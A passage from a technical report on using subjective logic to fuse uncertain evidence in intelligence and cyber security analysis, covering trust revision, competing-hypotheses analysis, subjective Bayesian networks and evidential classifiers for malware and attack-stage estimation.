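With a base rate of 0.5, the result of fusing the two opposed opinions cumulatively, (0.44, 0.44, 0.11), has the same projected probability as a vacuous opinion, but the problem is contradiction and not ignorance. Jøsang, Cho and Chen, in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, give the two conditions separate measures. Vacuity is the uncertainty mass u. Dissonance measures how evenly belief is split between answers that exclude each other:

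dissonance = Σ b(x) · [Σ b(y)·Bal(x, y)] / [Σ b(y)]

Bal(x, y) = 1 − |b(x) − b(y)| / (b(x) + b(y))

The outer sum covers every answer x, and the inner sums cover every answer y other than x. The balance, Bal, is 1 when two beliefs are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. For a yes/no question, the expression reduces to twice the smaller of b and d. Fusing the opposed opinions therefore gives a dissonance of 0.89 and a vacuity of 0.11. For the server, the cumulative result has a dissonance of 0.14 and a vacuity of 0.24, so missing evidence is a bigger problem there than conflicting evidence.

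Questions with more than two answers can also involve vagueness. If one source blames hacking group A and another blames group B, the fused belief might be 0.4 for each, with a dissonance of 0.8. If a single source knows only that the intruder was A or B, because the two groups use the same tools, it can assign a belief of 0.8 to "A or B". This opinion is vague but has no dissonance. The projected probabilities are the same in both cases if the base rates are equal, but in the vague case nobody is mistaken, so searching for an unreliable source would waste time.

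Dissonance is an imperfect sign that sources disagree. Eight items of evidence for a claim and eight against it give the same opinion whether they came from two sources that completely disagree or from one source with a mixed record. Consensus-and-compromise fusion turns most of a contradiction into vacuity, and maximising the uncertainty removes the dissonance entirely. The analyst should therefore keep the separate opinions and compare them before fusing. Jøsang, Cho and Chen left for future work whether their measures improve decisions.

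### Lowering trust in sources that conflict

Conflict between sources can itself be evidence about their reliability. The method that Jøsang and colleagues propose for trust revision starts with a degree of conflict between two discounted opinions:

DC = |P₁ − P₂| · (1 − u₁) · (1 − u₂)

The two certainty factors keep the degree of conflict low when either source is unsure, since an uncertain opinion carries little weight in fusion. Each source's share of the blame for the conflict is proportional to its uncertainty, so the share of source 1 is u₁/(u₁ + u₂). The revision amount, m, is that share multiplied by DC. The analyst multiplies the belief and the uncertainty in the trust opinion by 1 − m and adds the amount removed to the disbelief. This also multiplies the projected trust by 1 − m.

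Suppose the server's administrator inspects it and reports that it is clean, with the opinion (0, 0.9, 0.1). The analyst trusts the administrator at 0.6, so the discounted opinion is (0, 0.54, 0.46). Its projected probability is 0.05, compared with 0.67 for the detector, and the degree of conflict is 0.24. Trust revision attributes 62 per cent of the conflict to the administrator and 38 per cent to the detector, so trust in the administrator falls from 0.60 to 0.51 and trust in the detector falls from 0.80 to 0.73. When the two reports are combined by cumulative fusion, the revision barely changes the probability, from 0.50 to 0.48, but raises the uncertainty from 0.21 to 0.27.

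Jøsang and colleagues simulated pairs of advisers with different levels of honesty and measured whether the method lowered trust most in the adviser whose advice was most wrong. The correlation was 0.33 for advisers of random honesty. It rose to 0.77 when the adviser under revision told the truth 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. It fell to −0.05 when the roles were reversed. The method therefore works best when the analyst already has a good source to compare with a bad one.

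They also warn that honest sources can disagree. Two people may have observed the server before and after the break-in, or each may have seen a short, unrepresentative sample. Trust revision is appropriate only when both sources describe the same situation at the same time.

Arunkumar and colleagues use a different test, in which two opinions conflict if one source's belief and the other's disbelief add up to more than 1, because no single opinion could then contain both. In their example, Peter's report that a road is safe implies the opinion (0, 0.8, 0.2) on whether someone has bombed it, while Jane's report implies (0.675, 0, 0.325). Jane's belief and Peter's disbelief add up to 1.475, so the opinions conflict. One remedy is to delete the less trusted opinion, or both if the sources are equally trusted. Another is to discount both until the sum is exactly 1, with the less trusted source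 losing proportionally more. In the example, discounting lowers Jane's belief to 0.44 and Peter's disbelief to 0.56, and raises the uncertainty after cumulative fusion from 0.14 to 0.33.

This test is too strict for sources with long records. For example, the opinions (0.60, 0.38, 0.02) and (0.55, 0.43, 0.02) nearly agree, but they count as conflicting because the belief in the first (0.60) and the disbelief in the second (0.43) add up to 1.03. Deletion would then remove at least one of two good sources. The measure that Jøsang and colleagues use gives a degree of conflict of only 0.05.

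A more dangerous weakness of their measure is that it lowers trust more in the less certain source. Suppose the intruder takes over the account of an administrator whom the analyst trusts at 0.95 and uses it to report with near certainty, (0, 0.99, 0.01), that the server is clean. Trust in the detector then falls from 0.80 to 0.50, but trust in the administrator falls only to 0.88. The formula measures disagreement and cannot identify which source is wrong, so in a conflict like this the analyst should examine the server or find a third source before lowering trust in either one.

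## Reasoning from evidence to competing hypotheses

The detector, the threat feed and the administrator each gave an opinion on whether the server is compromised. Much evidence is less direct. Suppose the security team finds that the server contacts an unfamiliar outside address every ten minutes. Intruders often set up such contacts so that the server can receive their commands, but a badly configured backup program can produce the same pattern. The analyst has to work out how much the contacts should change the probability of compromise.

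### From cause to sign and back

The analyst needs two conditional probabilities, one for each state of the server. Suppose that 80 per cent of compromised servers make regular contacts of this kind, and that 10 per cent of clean servers do.

Deduction reasons in the direction of these conditionals, from cause to sign. Cumulative fusion of the detector and the feed put the probability of compromise at 0.71, so the probability of finding the contacts is

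0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.1 = 0.60

The analyst can calculate this before anyone looks at the traffic.

Abduction reasons in the opposite direction, from sign to cause, and it needs the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1, 100 servers in every 1,000 are compromised, and 80 of those make the contacts. So do 90 of the 900 clean ones. Of the 170 servers that make the contacts, 80 are compromised, which gives a probability of 0.47. Bayes' rule is the same calculation for any base rate a:

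P(compromised, given the contacts) = 0.8a / (0.8a + 0.1(1 − a))

An analyst who ignores the base rate will take the 80 per cent as the probability of compromise. With the isolation threshold at 0.65, that mistake would take the server offline because of the contacts alone. *Conditional Reasoning with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2008) gives a medical example in which a test detects 99.99 per cent of infections and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of healthy people. A positive result means a 91 per cent chance of infection if one person in 100 is infected, but only 9 per cent if one in 10,000 is. Jøsang thinks people make this error because they find it more natural to reason from cause to effect. Lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy.

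An analyst who has already weighed other evidence uses the resulting probability in place of the base rate. If that probability is 0.71, the contacts raise the probability of compromise to 0.95, and their absence would lower it to 0.36. This is valid only if the contacts were not part of what set off the detector. Otherwise the analyst counts the same traffic twice.

### Conditional opinions

The figures of 80 and 10 per cent are themselves uncertain, and a conditional opinion can represent that. It is an ordinary opinion about one proposition on the supposition that another is true or false. Suppose the analyst considers the 80 per cent worth 8 observations, because the team has seen few compromised servers, and the 10 per cent worth 38. The base rate of the contacts is 0.17, the 170 servers in 1,000. With W = 2, the method for turning a judgement into an opinion gives:

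| Contacts, supposing the server is | b | d | u | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Clean | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In subjective deduction, the projected probability comes from the ordinary formula, so it is again 0.60. The uncertainty needs a rule of its own, which Ivanovska and colleagues set out. It is a weighted average:

u = b·u₁ + d·u₀ + u_s·u_v

Here b, d and u_s are the belief, disbelief and uncertainty about the server, u₁ and u₀ are the uncertainties of the two conditional opinions, and u_v is the uncertainty the conclusion would have if nothing were known about the server. The analyst sets u_v to the largest uncertainty that keeps belief and disbelief in the contacts each no lower than the smaller of its two conditional values, because at least that much of each holds whichever state the server is in. In the example u_v is 0.46, and with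 the fused opinion of (0.689, 0.069, 0.242) about the server, u is 0.25 and the full result is (0.56, 0.19, 0.25). The overall recall that Herd and colleagues calculated for their object detector is also a deduction, with the weather and time of day in place of the server's state.

Abduction first inverts the conditional opinions, so that they are about the server given the contacts, and then applies deduction. Bayes' rule gives the projected probability of 0.47 but does not determine the uncertainty, because with a base rate of 0.1, every opinion from (0.47, 0.53, 0) to (0.41, 0, 0.59) projects to 0.47. Ivanovska and colleagues describe a procedure, which they call a heuristic, that starts from the maximum uncertainty, 0.59. It then adjusts this value using the average uncertainty of the conditional opinions and the "irrelevance" of the sign, meaning how little the sign depends on the server's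 state.

A more statistical approach treats the two conditionals as Beta distributions and propagates their spread through Bayes' rule. The distributions here have parameters (8, 2) and (4, 36), with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.05. To a first approximation, the probability of compromise then has a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The Beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation has an uncertainty of 0.13, so the opinion is (0.46, 0.41, 0.13). Averaging over the two distributions exactly gives a mean near 0.50, so the approximation error is noticeable even in this small case.

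About nine tenths of that spread comes from the figure for clean servers, even though it is based on nearly five times as many observations. This is because an error of 0.05 is large relative to 0.10 but small relative to 0.80. The team should therefore check the traffic of more clean servers, rather than track down more compromised ones, to get a firmer answer.

Jøsang (2008), in *Abductive Reasoning with Uncertainty*, shows what happens when nobody knows how common a sign is without its supposed cause. His example has aliens who can measure the Earth's temperature but not see its industry, and who wonder whether humans are emitting carbon dioxide. Humans have emitted it for only a sliver of the planet's history, so he sets the base rate at 0.1. If warming is rare without emissions, observing it leads to the opinion (0.62, 0, 0.38), which projects to 0.66. If the aliens know nothing about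 warming without emissions, the result is (0.08, 0.01, 0.91), which projects to 0.17. (One opinion printed for the first case makes warming likely without emissions, which would give about 0.10, so it is probably a misprint.)

Jøsang's 2008 method multiplies and divides opinions. His *Belief Calculus* warns that these operations can produce impossible values even from valid inputs, and that the distribution matching a derived opinion may not be the correct one.

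### Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses

Most intelligence questions involve more than two possible answers and many pieces of evidence. Richard Heuer, a methods specialist at the CIA, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for such questions in the mid to late 1970s. He wanted to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fitted the facts, since others might fit equally well.

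The analyst first lists every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who hold different views, and then all the significant evidence, including expected evidence that is missing. These go into a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis and deletes items that do not help distinguish between the hypotheses. The most likely hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it. The analyst then checks how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, reports on all the hypotheses, and lists future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

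Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well does not help an analyst choose between them, however much of it there is. If the hypotheses about the server are an intruder, a faulty backup program and an authorised security test, the regular contacts fit all three. A calendar with no test scheduled counts against only the security test.

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes the scoring rule in the current version of the method. An inconsistent item of evidence adds one point against a hypothesis and a highly inconsistent item adds two, with adjustments for the credibility of the evidence. Consistent items add nothing. The rule does not use base rates, so a hypothesis that was very improbable to begin with can rank first because there is little evidence against it.

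### Pope and Jøsang's version

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, Pope and Jøsang (2005) replaced the middle steps of Heuer's procedure with calculations on opinions, and built software called ShEBA to do them. The hypotheses must be defined so that exactly one is true. The analyst gives each hypothesis a base rate and decides whether each item of evidence is causal or diagnostic, which Pope and Jøsang call "derivative".

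Analysts reason by deduction from causal evidence, which helps bring the hypothesis about, and by abduction from diagnostic evidence, which accompanies the hypothesis. The distinction matters because an analyst who confuses the two may ask the wrong question and reach the wrong conclusion. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst who asks how likely the warning would be if missiles were on their way may conclude that the warning makes missiles more likely. But Kennedy meant the warning to deter, so the better question is how likely missiles are, given the warning.

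An analyst can make the opposite mistake with krypton gas, a by-product of nuclear enrichment. If krypton turns up in a Middle Eastern country, an analyst who asks how likely an enrichment programme is, given the gas, will probably conclude that one is very likely. Asking instead how likely the gas would be without a programme may remind the analyst that oil companies use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. Pope and Jøsang took this example from Frank Stech and Christopher Elässer of the MITRE Corporation, who had adapted Heuer's method to detect deception.

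Pope and Jøsang (2005) give their own example in a set of briefing charts, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic (ACH-SL)*. In 1993, after foiling an Iraqi plot to kill former president George Bush, the United States is considering an air strike on Iraq's intelligence headquarters, and analysts must judge how Iraq would respond. The three hypotheses, each with a base rate of one third, are no retaliation, minor retaliation by sponsoring a small terrorist act, and major retaliation such as an attempted bombing inside the United States. The six items of evidence include whether Iraq's governing council wants to provoke the United States, whether Saddam Hussein would lose face by doing nothing, and whether Iraqi embassies have orders to tighten security.

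The council's wishes are causal evidence. Pope and Jøsang judge that "no retaliation" would be much less likely if the council wished to provoke and slightly more likely if it did not. They give no figures, but probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, respectively, would fit. If the analyst thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the council wants to provoke, deduction gives "no retaliation" a probability of 0.31, slightly below its base rate.

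The embassies' precautions are diagnostic. They would probably accompany a major attack, but Shi'ite uprisings and Kurdish guerrillas could also explain them. If the probability of precautions is 0.8 with a major attack and 0.4 without one, observing them raises the probability of major retaliation from 0.33 to 0.50, and their absence lowers it to 0.14.

The model also shows which evidence discriminates between hypotheses. Heuer's analysts had to judge this directly, but Pope and Jøsang calculate it from the judgements already made. For a complete set of hypotheses h and an item of evidence e,

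diagnosticity = ½ Σ |P(h given e) − P(h given not e)|

Diagnosticity runs from 0, for evidence that makes no difference, to 1. If the question is simply whether there will be major retaliation, the embassies' precautions score 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36. The contacts score 0.45 on whether the server is compromised. The analyst can calculate diagnosticity before knowing whether the evidence is true, and so can use it to decide what to collect next.

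An item of evidence can have high overall diagnosticity but separate some pairs of hypotheses poorly. Pope and Jøsang describe an item that makes one of three hypotheses certain if the item is true, and gives the other two probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65 if it is false. Its diagnosticity is 1 overall but only 0.3 between those two.

### Equal base rates and the fusion step

Pope and Jøsang use measured base rates where they exist. For one-off events, they recommend equal base rates and strongly discourage any others, because they worry that an analyst will build evidence into the base rate and then count it again in the model. The worry is reasonable, but choosing equal base rates is also a judgement, and it can determine the result.

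In an example from Jøsang's *Conditional Reasoning with Subjective Logic*, country B's spies watch the troops of country A, which may be planning no aggression, minor operations or a full invasion.

| Country A's plan | No troop movement | Minor movement | Full mobilisation | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aggression | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Minor operations | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
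| Invasion | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The spies are sure that troops are moving, but think minor movement and full mobilisation equally likely. Abduction then gives probabilities of 0.54 for no aggression, 0.31 for minor operations and 0.15 for invasion. Jøsang considers these figures misleading because they don't show the underlying uncertainty. With equal base rates, the same evidence gives 0.21, 0.42 and 0.38, so no aggression changes from the most likely outcome to the least likely.

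Equal base rates are also built into the conditionals. Pope and Jøsang require the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is false to be the plain average of its probabilities under the other hypotheses, which is correct only if those hypotheses are equally likely. Averaging saves work, and the claims of a US patent on the procedure, *Intelligence analysis method and system using subjective logic*, require only the likelihood of diagnostic evidence if each hypothesis is true.

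ShEBA's final step has a more serious problem. After deriving a separate opinion on a hypothesis from each item of evidence, ShEBA combines these opinions with the consensus operator, which is cumulative fusion. In the server example, the detector and the feed together gave a probability of compromise of 0.71, and the contacts alone give the opinion (0.46, 0.41, 0.13). Fusing the two opinions gives a probability of 0.60. The contacts therefore lower the probability of compromise, even though they are eight times as likely on a compromised server as on a clean one. Bayes' rule raised it to 0.95.

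This happens because cumulative fusion treats each opinion as a sample from the same process. It counts the contacts' 0.47 as about seven observations for compromise and six against, which pulls 0.71 down towards 0.5. But 0.47 is far above the base rate of 0.1, and different signs of the same cause should reinforce one another. If two independent signs each raise an even chance to 0.75, Bayes' rule gives 0.90 for the two together, while fusing two well-supported opinions of 0.75 gives barely more than 0.75.

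Ivanovska and colleagues describe a method that avoids this problem. It keeps the conditionals in the direction from hypothesis to evidence, multiplies them together for each hypothesis, and then inverts the result once. This is the ordinary Bayesian treatment of independent pieces of evidence, and an analyst using opinions with several pieces should prefer it to drawing a conclusion from each one and fusing the conclusions.

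### A randomised test of the original technique

Dhami and colleagues tested Heuer's technique on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They trained a randomly chosen half for half a day and told them to use the technique, while the rest worked as they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the region's population, and the analysts knew what share of each tribe had each of twelve traits, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language. If the traits are independent within each tribe, the most probable tribe is the Conda, at 46 per cent, followed by the Dengo, at 31 per cent.

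| | Trained in the technique | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence discriminates | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The training changed how the analysts worked without making them more accurate. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, so the study tested the technique as people use it after brief training. The analysts averaged 14 months' experience, and a sample of this size could miss a moderate benefit. Real intelligence is also less neat than the figures in the study, though Dhami and colleagues see no reason why the technique should do better on messier problems.

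Neglecting base rates leads to a serious error in this task. An analyst who combined all twelve traits perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would judge the Acanda, the smallest tribe, most likely, at 36 per cent.

The experiment did not include the subjective-logic version, so its results are only weak evidence of how that version would perform. However, the version's fusion step favours the wrong tribe when applied to the same figures. Deriving a probability from each trait separately, with the correct base rates, and then fusing the twelve results with equal, small uncertainties gives the Dengo 41 per cent and the Conda 30 per cent. These figures are close to the population shares the analyst started with. Multiplying the conditionals gives the correct answer.

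*An evidential model for the analysis of competing hypotheses* instead uses the belief functions of Dempster–Shafer theory. It draws on recent work that describes neural networks in terms of belief functions. The model represents uncertainty both about the evidence and about how strongly it weighs for or against each hypothesis. The paper automates part of the procedure and illustrates it with a case study, which does not test its accuracy. It leaves measuring conflict between items of evidence for future work.

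Argument-based tools record why an analyst thinks an item counts against a hypothesis, which a matrix does not. Arg-ACH adds premises and critical questions to Heuer's method. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of 20 students in which Arg-ACH users stated their assumptions more explicitly and reasoned more repeatably than users of the plain method, but it is unclear whether their judgements were more accurate. CISpaces, a tool in which analysts build and challenge arguments together, has a similar purpose. Analysts can also attach opinions to the steps of an argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) does this for safety cases. It combines independent claims with the "and" and "or" operators, and uses cumulative fusion where independent pieces of support back the same claim.

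### Subjective Bayesian networks

Evidence often bears on a question through several steps. An intruder causes the contacts, the contacts may set off the detector, and the feed may have its own information about the address. In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. A subjective Bayesian network replaces these probabilities with conditional opinions.

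Ivanovska and colleagues distinguish this from a fused network, in which the analyst gives a separate set of conditional opinions for each arrow. An expert may have a view on the chance of an attack given troop movements, and another given political relations, but be unable to say how the two interact. A fused network combines the conclusions drawn from each view. This is convenient, but it brings back the problem of signs that fail to reinforce one another.

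In either kind of network, the projected probabilities are easy to calculate, but they do not determine the opinions, because infinitely many opinions share any one projected probability. The exact approach treats every entry in the tables as a Beta or Dirichlet distribution and calculates the resulting spread in the answer. This is feasible only for the smallest networks.

*Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018) uses an approximation called subjective belief propagation. Each node receives messages carrying predictions from its causes and observed evidence from its effects. These messages are opinions, each with a projected probability and an amount of evidence behind it, rather than the probabilities used in an ordinary network. The node combines its messages, approximates the result with a Beta distribution that has roughly the right mean and variance, and passes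 that on. In simulations, the stated uncertainty matched the actual errors well.

The method requires a network with only one path between any two nodes, and in 2018 it handled only yes/no variables. Real cases easily break the single-path condition. If the intruder causes both the contacts and some odd logins, and the detector responds to both, there are two paths from intruder to detector. *SOLBP* (2022) extends the approach to networks with such loops. *Uncertain Bayesian Networks* (2022) addresses learning the tables from incomplete records, which are common in security because nobody may ever establish whether a given server was compromised.

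### Choosing a route through a divided city

Kaplan and colleagues illustrate the approach with an invented peacekeeping operation. A commander must send medical supplies to a hospital through a city divided between two factions, the Capulets and the Montagues. Route A crosses Capulet territory, Route C crosses Montague territory, and Route B runs along the border past a market. The Capulets are friendly towards the peacekeepers on 90 per cent of days and the Montagues on 10 per cent. When a faction turns hostile, attendance at its civic centre usually rises. Violence in the market is likely only when both factions are hostile.

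An evidential neural network, which outputs amounts of evidence, classifies camera footage of the market as normal or violent. A subjective Bayesian network combines its opinion with attendance at the civic centres. The peacekeepers learned the conditional opinions in the Bayesian network from only 100 days of records. The table shows the resulting opinions that each route is safe, as (b, d, u).

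| Route | Nothing observed | Capulet attendance normal, Montague high, market calm | Both normal, market calm | Both normal, market violent | Both normal, camera undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) | (0.92, 0.06, 0.02) | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.66, 0.15, 0.19) | (0.88, 0.09, 0.03) |
| B | (0.77, 0.21, 0.02) | (0.91, 0.07, 0.02) | (0.91, 0.07, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.50, 0.48) | (0.79, 0.08, 0.13) |
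| C | (0.21, 0.77, 0.02) | (0.13, 0.84, 0.03) | (0.54, 0.37, 0.09) | (0.54, 0.37, 0.09) | (0.55, 0.36, 0.09) |

More observations can increase the uncertainty, because fewer of the recorded days match them. With nothing observed, all 100 days are relevant. Once the commander knows that Montague attendance is normal, only the days on which it was normal are relevant, about 17 in 100, and the uncertainty about Route C rises from 0.02 to 0.09. Violence in the market while both attendances are normal is rarer still. It happens about once in 470 days by the probabilities that Kaplan and colleagues built into the scenario, so the records probably contain no such day. The uncertainty about Route B rises to 0.48, which is equivalent to having about two relevant days of records. An ordinary Bayesian network would give a single probability for Route B without showing that almost no evidence supports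 it.

The opinion on Route C does not change when violence breaks out, which is harder to justify. Violence is a sign that both factions are hostile, so by the scenario's own probabilities it should make the Montague route look more dangerous.

In the last column, the camera's classifier returns a vacuous opinion. The commander's staff watch the footage and see people performing a synchronised dance, which was not in the classifier's training data. Experts explain that it is a ritual in which the two factions prepare to attack a common enemy, and the commander sends a heavily armed escort.

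Kaplan and colleagues call this a theoretical demonstration, and they invented its outcome as well as its setup. It relies on the classifier returning a vacuous opinion for the dance, but evidential networks vary in how much uncertainty they express. The final opinion on Route B would not have alarmed anyone by itself, since it projects to a probability of 0.86 that the route is safe, with an uncertainty of only 0.13. The opinion from the camera prompts the staff to look at the footage, so a commander shown only the final opinion would have missed the warning. Kaplan and colleagues list tracing uncertainty back to the observations that cause it among the unsolved problems.

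## Applying the method to cyber situational awareness

A security team needs to know whether there is an intrusion, how far it has gone, who is behind it and what it threatens. Subjective logic has a step for addressing each of these questions.

| Question | Step | In the server example |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an intrusion? | Discount the sources by trust and fuse their opinions | The detector and the feed together give 0.71 |
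| How far has it gone? | Form an opinion with a separate belief for each stage | The regular outside contacts suggest a late stage |
| Who is behind it? | Weigh competing hypotheses | Several hacking groups, some of which share tools |
| What does it threaten? | Reason forward with conditional opinions and the "and" and "or" operators | Whether the intruder can get from the server to other systems |

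Security teams often divide an intrusion into the stages of the "kill chain", which the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. The stages are reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The server's regular contacts with an unfamiliar address fit command and control, the sixth stage. If an intruder is making these contacts, the earlier stages should have left traces too, and a thorough search that finds none would make a compromise less likely.

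### A proposal for joining detection to reasoning

*Self-Aware Effective Identification and Response to Viral Cyber Threats* (Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues, 2021) proposes a system that would help with most of these questions. It is a position paper that argues for a design and illustrates it without testing the complete system. It appears in the proceedings of the *13th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, an annual meeting run by NATO CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn. The proposal covers advanced persistent threats, in which skilled attackers try to stay inside a network for a long time, and leaves lesser attacks to existing tools.

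Baroni and colleagues want the system to represent uncertainty, recognise events that are linked over time, and consider what a response would reveal to the attackers. They also want the analyst to remain at the centre, sharing a vocabulary with the system and able to ask it to justify its advice or show alternatives. They suggest a restricted form of English for these exchanges, but say that no one has yet comprehensively assessed such languages.

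Baroni and colleagues illustrate uncertainty with a classifier that sorts program files into malware and normal software. An ordinary softmax network divides every possible file between the two classes, so it can report high confidence even where it had no training data. They instead use an evidential network, which returns a Beta distribution with parameters 7 and 5 for one borderline piece of malware. With W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5, that is the opinion (0.50, 0.33, 0.17), with a projected probability of 0.58. The middle 95 per cent of the distribution runs from 0.31 to 0.83. The analyst would see a label meaning about even chances, with low confidence. If the attacker altered the file just enough to push the probability slightly below 0.5, the label would stay the same. They say that a softmax classifier would switch to "normal" with high confidence.

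This contrast is probably too strong. The paper describes softmax confidence as low near the boundary between the classes, so a slight change should produce a low-confidence "normal" unless the boundary is very steep. The dataset was made up for the illustration and has only two features. The ten items of evidence behind the opinion also aren't ten examined files, since the amount of evidence an evidential network outputs depends on its training settings.

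A single suspicious file is rarely enough to show whether an attack is under way, so the next layer of the system links events. Neural networks turn raw logs into simple events, such as a visit to a suspicious site or the download of a program. Another detector then examines the program and gives a verdict with a likelihood and a confidence. A symbolic rule combines these into a "complex event", here the delivery stage of a possible attack. Experts can write the rules, or a program can learn them from labelled sequences. Because attackers keep changing their tools, Baroni and colleagues favour methods that train the detectors using only the raw logs, the rules and the final labels. They have some supporting evidence from synthetic data but say much remains to be done.

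The paper gives no formula for the uncertainty of the complex event. Subjective logic's "and" operator assumes that the events are independent, but a program from a suspicious site is more likely to be malware than other programs are. The analyst should therefore use a conditional opinion about the program given the site.

The proposal also treats a response as a message to the attackers. Suppose the organisation recognises the malware only because it has a private collection of samples. If it blocks the attack at once, the attackers may learn that their malware is known. But if a public list already names the site used in the attack, the block has an ordinary explanation and reveals little. Baroni and colleagues suggest estimating how much a response would reveal with controlled query evaluation, a technique for answering database queries without giving away secrets. Sometimes the best response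 is to do nothing for a while. In 1986, staff at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory found intruders in a relatively low-value network and watched them for nearly a year, which eventually linked the intruders to the KGB.

### Estimating how far an attack has gone

Intervening too early in an attack may prompt the attackers to change their methods, but waiting lets the damage grow. In *Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification*, Gaudenzi, Nodari and colleagues trained an evidential network to estimate the stage of an attack. They posted the study in August 2025, and the workshop version came out in January 2026. The team included Sensoy and Kaplan, who helped devise evidential deep learning, and Cerutti, who worked on the 2021 proposal.

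The scenario runs in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator that represents a network as a graph of machines and lets a software agent attack it. Every machine can reach every other. The agent has to find a credential on one machine and use it to enter a target machine, which is otherwise blocked. The simulator picks both machines at random for each run. The attack has three stages, in which the agent is looking for the credential, has the credential but has not reached the target, or has reached the target.

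The neural network receives a window of successive time steps. Each step has 30 features that describe the state of the simulated network and two bits, called labels, that indicate whether the agent has obtained the credential and whether it has reached the target. These events separate the stages, so a defender with reliable labels would already know most of what the neural network is meant to infer.

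The network outputs evidence for each of the three stages. As in other evidential networks, the uncertainty is u = K/S, with K = 3 here. If the evidence is 1, 6 and 0, u is 0.3 and the middle stage has an expected probability of 0.7. The simulation contains only attacks, and Gaudenzi and colleagues compare it to a honeypot, a decoy system where all activity is suspect. The stage probabilities are therefore conditional on an intruder being present. On a real server with a 0.71 probability of compromise, the chance that an intruder is present and at the middle stage would be 0.71 × 0.7, or about 0.50.

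The network was trained to produce evidence for genuine examples but not for corrupted ones. Gaudenzi and colleagues made the corrupted examples by flipping each bit of a genuine one with a probability of 40 per cent, at which conventional classifiers did about as badly as random guessing. They then ran an automatic search for the training settings that gave the lowest uncertainty on clean validation data, so low uncertainty on clean data is partly a result of the search.

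Gaudenzi and colleagues say that the method needs no explicit out-of-distribution data. Nobody had to collect any, but the corrupted examples serve the same purpose. The tests used the same kind of corruption, at levels of 0, 20 and 40 per cent, so they can't show how the network would respond to other kinds of unfamiliar input. The researchers hope that high uncertainty will reveal changes in attackers' tactics, but a new tactic would produce orderly activity, unlike random bit flips.

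For comparison they trained ten conventional classifiers. The best two, gradient boosting and a support vector classifier, both had an accuracy of 0.826, and logistic regression had 0.824. All ten accuracies are multiples of 1/409, which suggests a test set of 409 cases. In that case the best two classifiers were right 338 times and logistic regression 337 times, a difference too small to rank them. The worst classifier, a recurrent network, had an accuracy of 0.580, and its other scores are exactly what it would get by always choosing the most common stage. About 58 per cent of the cases must therefore belong to one stage, so 0.58 is the fair baseline for judging the 0.826.

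On clean data, the evidential network's uncertainty was low for correct answers and higher for wrong ones, so a team could use it to pick out answers that need checking. This difference shrank as label noise increased. Noise in the observations raised the uncertainty, so it marked those inputs as unusual.

The size of the two inputs explains much of this. Two label bits have only four possible patterns, so a corrupted pair usually looks like a genuine one. With 30 observation bits and 20 per cent noise, a time step has about a 1 in 800 chance of staying unchanged, and a corrupted one rarely resembles real activity. If an intruder replaced one normal log entry with another, the false entry would also look genuine. The network would give a wrong answer with low uncertainty, because u measures how unfamiliar an input is, not whether it is true.

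At high noise, the network's accuracy fell below one third, the level expected from guessing randomly among three stages. It tended to choose the rarest stage, which Gaudenzi and colleagues attribute to the imbalance in the training data. The effect disappeared when they artificially balanced the data, but they had too little data to pursue this. They report that the best conventional classifier's accuracy fell more sharply as noise increased, probably because it relied more on the labels.

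Gaudenzi and colleagues describe the network's confidence as calibrated, but they show only that its uncertainty differs between right and wrong answers. The uncertainty can therefore help rank answers, but the stated probabilities may not match how often the answers are right. They tested one small scenario and did not repeat the training with different random starting points, so some of the result may be luck. They list repeated runs and more varied scenarios as future work.

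### Ontologies with no place for uncertainty

Analysts usually need reports from other organisations to work out who is behind an intrusion, and these reports are easier to combine if everyone uses the same terms. An ontology provides such terms in a formal vocabulary of things and relations that software can process. In the same NATO CCDCOE volume, Vasileios Mavroeidis, Jøsang and two others show how agreed vocabularies can help analysts infer the type of attacker. Baroni and colleagues add that such ontologies should represent uncertainty.

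*Uncertainty Representation and Reasoning Within the Threat Intelligence Domain* (Roothaert, September 2025) describes a new ontology, the Threat Intelligence Decision Ontology (TIDO). It records how analysts at national intelligence agencies reach a decision, including the evidence, hypotheses and options they considered. It covers national security threats in general, not only cyber attacks. An analyst can record that a piece of evidence supports or disputes a hypothesis, but not how strongly. Of the relevant questions that specialists wanted TIDO to answer, it could not fully answer 14, and 4 of those were about identifying missing information.

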